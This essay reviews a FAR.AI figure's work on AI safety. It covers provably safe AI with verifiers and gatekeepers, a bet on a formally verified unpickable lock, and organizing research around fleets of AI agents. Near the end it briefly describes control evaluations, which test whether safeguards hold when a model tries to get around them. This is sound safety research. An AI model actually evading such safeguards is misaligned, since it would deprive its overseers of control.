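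Smaller meetings that produce something specific are easier to judge. *Past Events* describes one in Berkeley in April 2024 that led to a position paper on giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. But the scientists had independently reached similar views beforehand, so some of them might have written a paper together anyway. It is also hard to tell which outcomes the Alignment Workshops caused. Jesse Hoogland launched Resolution, a new alignment organization, at the Seoul workshop, but he had presumably planned it well before he arrived.

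A lottery would help here, as it would with desks at FAR.Labs. FAR.AI turns many applicants away, so it could fill the last 30 places at random from the borderline applicants, then look up the publications of everyone in the draw two years later. The application form already collects most of the information needed, including the applicant's Scholar profile and whether they do safety research. A short survey could identify collaborations that never led to a paper.

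FAR.AI may already be collecting some of this. A 2026 job notice on Remotive, *Senior Programs & Strategy Manager @FAR.AI*, describes a role that includes tracking which relationships and outputs are worth pursuing after each event.

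## What Goldhaber thinks safety researchers should prioritize

Goldhaber doesn't appear to have published a general account of how an AI safety organization should set its priorities. The closest is a short LessWrong post in which he wrote that more leaders should shape their organizations' incentives and culture around "crunch time", the period when AI is quickly becoming very powerful. His views on what to work on appear mostly in two essays he co-wrote, one about proving that AI systems are safe and one about doing research with AI agents, and neither is a statement of FAR.AI's position.

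### Proving that a system is safe

The essay on proofs builds on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that followed the Berkeley meeting of April 2024. The paper describes a family of approaches that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Goldhaber is ninth of its 17 authors. He later wrote that an early post about David Dalrymple's research agenda had convinced him the agenda was crazy but "maybe not impossible", and had led him to work on a multi-author manifesto, presumably this paper.

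Developers mostly check AI systems by testing them and fixing what goes wrong, but nobody can test every input, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Guaranteed Safe AI adds three parts between an AI system and the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model. The system can act only if the action passes.

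Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, gave the example of a machine that makes DNA. A biosafety board draws up a list of allowed sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI and the machine blocks everything else. The gatekeeper doesn't need to understand how the AI works. For harder tasks, the AI would have to supply a proof along with its solution, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

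The world model doesn't have to be exact either, as Nora Ammann, also a co-author, explained in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not its exact value. If that prediction is correct and the equipment is safe up to 60, that is enough. Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a trusted backup if its surroundings stopped matching the model.

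### Preparing for better tools

In 2023, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed a strict version of this approach based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets a written specification. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) turned it into a list of projects.

They thought AI might well transform the economy by 2030, and that a chance above 10% would be enough reason to start preparing immediately. Attackers would have powerful AI too, while power grids and banks still ran on flawed software. They also thought a pause in AI development wouldn't last, because any country that kept going could gain an advantage. They wanted detailed plans ready for when a disaster created demand for secure infrastructure, because societies tend not to act until then.

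Their rule is to prepare for powerful future AI tools instead of putting a lot of effort into building systems with today's tools. In their example, a software team might spend a year building a system that uses AI to control an industrial process safely. Two years later, an AI tool might produce a formally verified version in an afternoon, given a specification.

On these numbers, the team that starts today still finishes about a year before the tool exists. Waiting saves a year of the team's labor, which it can use for specifications that the future tool will need anyway. So the rule makes sense when nobody urgently needs the system in the next two years, or when one good specification can serve many systems. It makes much less sense for safeguards on AI that companies are already deploying.

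The essay lists 14 projects. One is a library of reusable safety specifications, along with adversarial methods for finding gaps in them. Another is a set of small demonstration networks, such as a provably secure camera system, that people could adopt after a first AI disaster. The most concrete is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. The library fits the rule exactly, while the other two are small early projects meant to show that the method works.

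### What a proof can miss

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the group drafted the Guaranteed Safe AI paper and turned down co-authorship. He objected in the comments on the essay that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. He asked what a world model and specification for a biology lab would look like if they had to block unsafe outcomes but allow the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on gene drives.

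Goldhaber replied that the paper allows for the possibility of other routes to a guarantee, such as extracting understandable rules from a neural network. This fairly answers the charge that the paper dismisses other methods, but it doesn't address the biology lab. Omohundro's DNA machine comes closer to doing so. A proof would establish only that the machine follows the list, and people would still decide what belongs on it. But researchers often need sequences that nobody has made before, so the board would have to be quick as well as careful.

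Even a correct proof can rest on a wrong description of the world or of what people want. A commenter who had worked in cryptography wrote that, even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove schemes secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues that a proof about an AI may not apply to what it actually does, because we might be wrong about how the world works.

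Omohundro answered that every security proof applies to a stated class of attackers. For the most critical infrastructure, he wanted that class to include anything that obeys the laws of physics. In Rowhammer, an attack he gave as an example, a program accesses a row of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighboring rows. A proof about the chip's digital logic wouldn't rule out the attack, because it relies on the assumption that memory keeps its contents. Omohundro therefore wanted to model the chip's electromagnetic and material physics too. That would probably account for Rowhammer, but it's hard to know in advance which physical details matter.

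A model can also be so conservative that it's useless. Interval arithmetic, a simple way of computing safe bounds, tracks only the smallest and largest values each quantity can have. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0. But the method treats the two *x*'s as unrelated, as if one could be 0 while the other is 1, so it returns the range from −1 to 1. Omohundro gave this example and pointed out that better methods track such connections. Another commenter doubted that they would help enough with large language models, where the bounds grow so wide that they rule out nothing and much tighter ones may take far too long to compute.

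Omohundro conceded that bounding a whole language model may not be fruitful. He would let the model run any calculations, then require it to produce a simple program and a proof that the program is safe. The commenter thought this was almost certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if applied to every potentially dangerous use of AI. This is probably the most important disagreement, because it determines how much of AI the approach could cover. The approach looks promising for the controller of a chemical plant, where engineers can say fairly precisely what must never happen, but much less so for an assistant that talks to people. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when arguing that it's important.

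One commenter thought the program would take at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. Omohundro expected AIs to do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but still doubted that, in only a few years, programmers would change their habits or anyone could replace so much physical infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that the human response was "the great unknown" and suspected that big changes would come only after AI had caused disasters.

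### A bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against several of the projects and called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach." A lock is small, its purpose is easy to understand, and strangers can test it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified a lock design that can't be mechanically picked and made at least three matching locks. Goldhaber wins if those locks exist and experts have made credible attempts to pick one by the end of 2027 and failed. The design has to allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the experts can study it first. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it's unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half his stake to charity. A member of Lightcone, the nonprofit that used to run the other Berkeley office, agreed to settle disputes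 and expected to defer to a majority of its team.

Ignoring the charity clause, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning, *p*, satisfies 10,000*p* = 1,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/11, or about 9%. But several things have to go right for him to win. For example, if he thought a verified lock had a 70% chance of surviving the experts, then to break even he would need about a 13% chance that someone would make the locks in time.

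About six months later, Goldhaber told Hatfield-Dodds that his probability had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to have started by then, and none had. The bet was still about fair at just under 10%, but below 9% it would be a losing one. He didn't concede because he was unsure how much AI assistance alone might achieve.

In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds also called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" in the comments on Ammann's essay. Goldhaber thought this was unfair when the paper was less than a year old. ARIA, a British government research agency, and others were funding projects that should serve as tests, and no researcher he knew of had promised significant projects in 2024. Several explicitly wanted to do conceptual work first and then use upcoming AI tools. He agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

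A plan like this is hard to judge early, because people waiting for better tools and people making no progress will both have few results. A bet with a deadline makes it easier, and Goldhaber deserves credit for making one and reporting the bad news himself.

Goldhaber will almost certainly lose the bet, since less than a month is left and there is no sign of a formally verified lock. Hobbyists have built supposedly unpickable locks without proofs. Vedhathiri (2026), in *The Unpickable Lock*, describes one from the YouTube channel Works By Design that moves its whole mechanism out of reach when the key turns. Omohundro had suggested something similar in the comments, separating the part of a lock that reads the key from the part that checks it. But an expert picked a lock from the same channel, according to Freezenet's *Works By Design 'Unpickable' Lock Picked By Georgia Jim*. Trying to prove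 that lock secure might have revealed the weakness beforehand, provided that the definition of picking covered the expert's method.

### Theorems came faster than locks

The essay did much better on mathematics, where the forecast it reported has held up well. In August 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that many researchers in the area expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was already writing proofs that the program Lean could check. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are written for school students and have known answers, but by 2026 AI systems were also proving new results in research mathematics.

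Physical designs are far behind. The essay's hopeful scenario had groups adapting a language model in 2025 to rewrite the world's flawed software, and chipmakers using it to produce provably secure chips, but nothing on that scale happened.

One reason is that a famous conjecture already has a precise specification, while a lock doesn't. One commenter asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick, and someone has to settle many questions like that before there is anything to prove. Someone also has to want the proof enough to pay for it, and few lock buyers ask for one. Chip companies have supported formal methods for decades, mainly for digital circuits, because it's nearly impossible to fix a chip after selling it.

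The arrival of strong theorem provers makes the advice to work on specifications look better, but it also suggests that the commenter was right to worry about delays from people and physical infrastructure.

### Organizing research around AI agents

In *Building AI Research Fleets* (2025), Goldhaber and the alignment researcher Jesse Hoogland argued that safety researchers had prepared for the wrong kind of automation, in which an AI scientist takes over a human scientist's job. Factories divided craftsmen's work into specialized, repeatable tasks instead of building mechanical craftsmen. The essay predicts that research will change in a similar way, with many specialized AI agents reviewing papers, proving theorems and running experiments. Human researchers would become something like managers, answering the agents' requests for guidance.

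They thought AI could already do more than organizations knew how to use it for, and called this gap an "institutional overhang". The leading AI companies were building the infrastructure for automated research, so safety groups would have to adapt to stay relevant.

They advised organizations to keep good, up-to-date documentation, because AI tools work best with a lot of context, and to consider putting all their code in one repository and their notes in long shared documents. They also recommended making one person responsible for automation, experimenting, treating early mistakes as a chance to improve quality control, and sharing the results, since no single team can try everything. They warned against too much theorizing and told teams to start from their existing workflows, not from an ideal picture of automated research. Most of this takes few resources and would be useful even if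 the fleets never arrived, as good documentation also helps new human colleagues.

Commenters mostly agreed with the direction, but one disliked the word "fleets" because it assumes a particular design, when much automation consists of ordinary tools, scripts and plug-ins. This is a reasonable complaint about the vision, but it hardly affects the advice. Another thought the real bottleneck was that funders couldn't make grants quickly enough, and expected safety researchers to learn most of what they need from people automating other kinds of research. That expectation is probably right for general practices like documentation, but it is less convincing for judging whether an alignment result is sound, which other fields have little reason to study.

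A third worried that describing AI systems as workers could push companies to build more independent agents than they need, when a set of narrower services might be safer. A fourth pointed out that researchers would have to align whole fleets as well as individual agents. Goldhaber liked this last idea and suggested that researchers could automatically generate a simulation of a fleet from a file describing its setup, then use the simulation to test how well they could control the fleet.

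### Fleets in practice

By 2026, researchers had much better agents to try this with. One researcher built a tool for reviewing the work of many agents investigating an alignment question in parallel, and concluded that human attention was the main limit. Anyone with enough money can start 100 agents, but if each writes a report that takes half an hour to read, reviewing them all takes 50 hours, and many won't be worth reading.

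Goldhaber and Hoogland had expected a lot of waste and defended it. They imagined thousands of AI instances testing slight variations of an approach, with almost all of them failing. This can work well if the attempts are different enough. If each has a 1% chance of success and they are independent, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If all 100 take the same route, the chance is still 1%. The tool's developer found that agents often took similar routes and converged on the same three to five papers.

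Failures also have to be easy to discard. In mathematics they often are, because Lean can reject a bad proof without anyone reading it. Most alignment research has no comparable check, because an experiment on whether a model is deceptive can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Fleets will therefore probably help first with the parts of safety research that have clear tests. A commenter on the essay suggested a similar approach for software, with people writing the specifications and tests and AI writing the main code.

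The developer's experience mostly supports the advice on documentation. Carefully written research briefs seemed to help, while just telling agents to investigate something tended not to work. But agents with a shared knowledge base kept adding notes and rarely merged or removed old ones. A team that puts everything in one long document will need someone to prune it, which could be a good task for the person in charge of automation. These runs don't show how a large fleet would perform, because each used only three agents and the tool wasn't yet better than working with the agents directly.

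### Workflows before products

Goldhaber later applied similar reasoning to AI that helps people think. In May 2025, he helped announce a 12-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning at the Future of Life Foundation, which offered $25,000 to $50,000. He commented that he was unsure whether it made sense to invest in new custom applications, because better models might do much of what those applications would do anyway. He was more optimistic about exploring workflows. His examples were videos showing how to use OpenAI's o3 model for forecasting in grantmaking, and descriptions of meetings that used AI well, including the social norms the participants had agreed on.

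This is close to the rule in the essay with Omohundro, and it has a similar weakness. A workflow designed around one model's flaws can become obsolete as quickly as an application, although it usually takes much less work to replace.

He has also asked what prevents researchers from running 10 to 100 times as many control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to get around them. These evaluations may be among the better jobs for a research fleet, because it is often fairly easy to tell whether an attack got past the safeguards.
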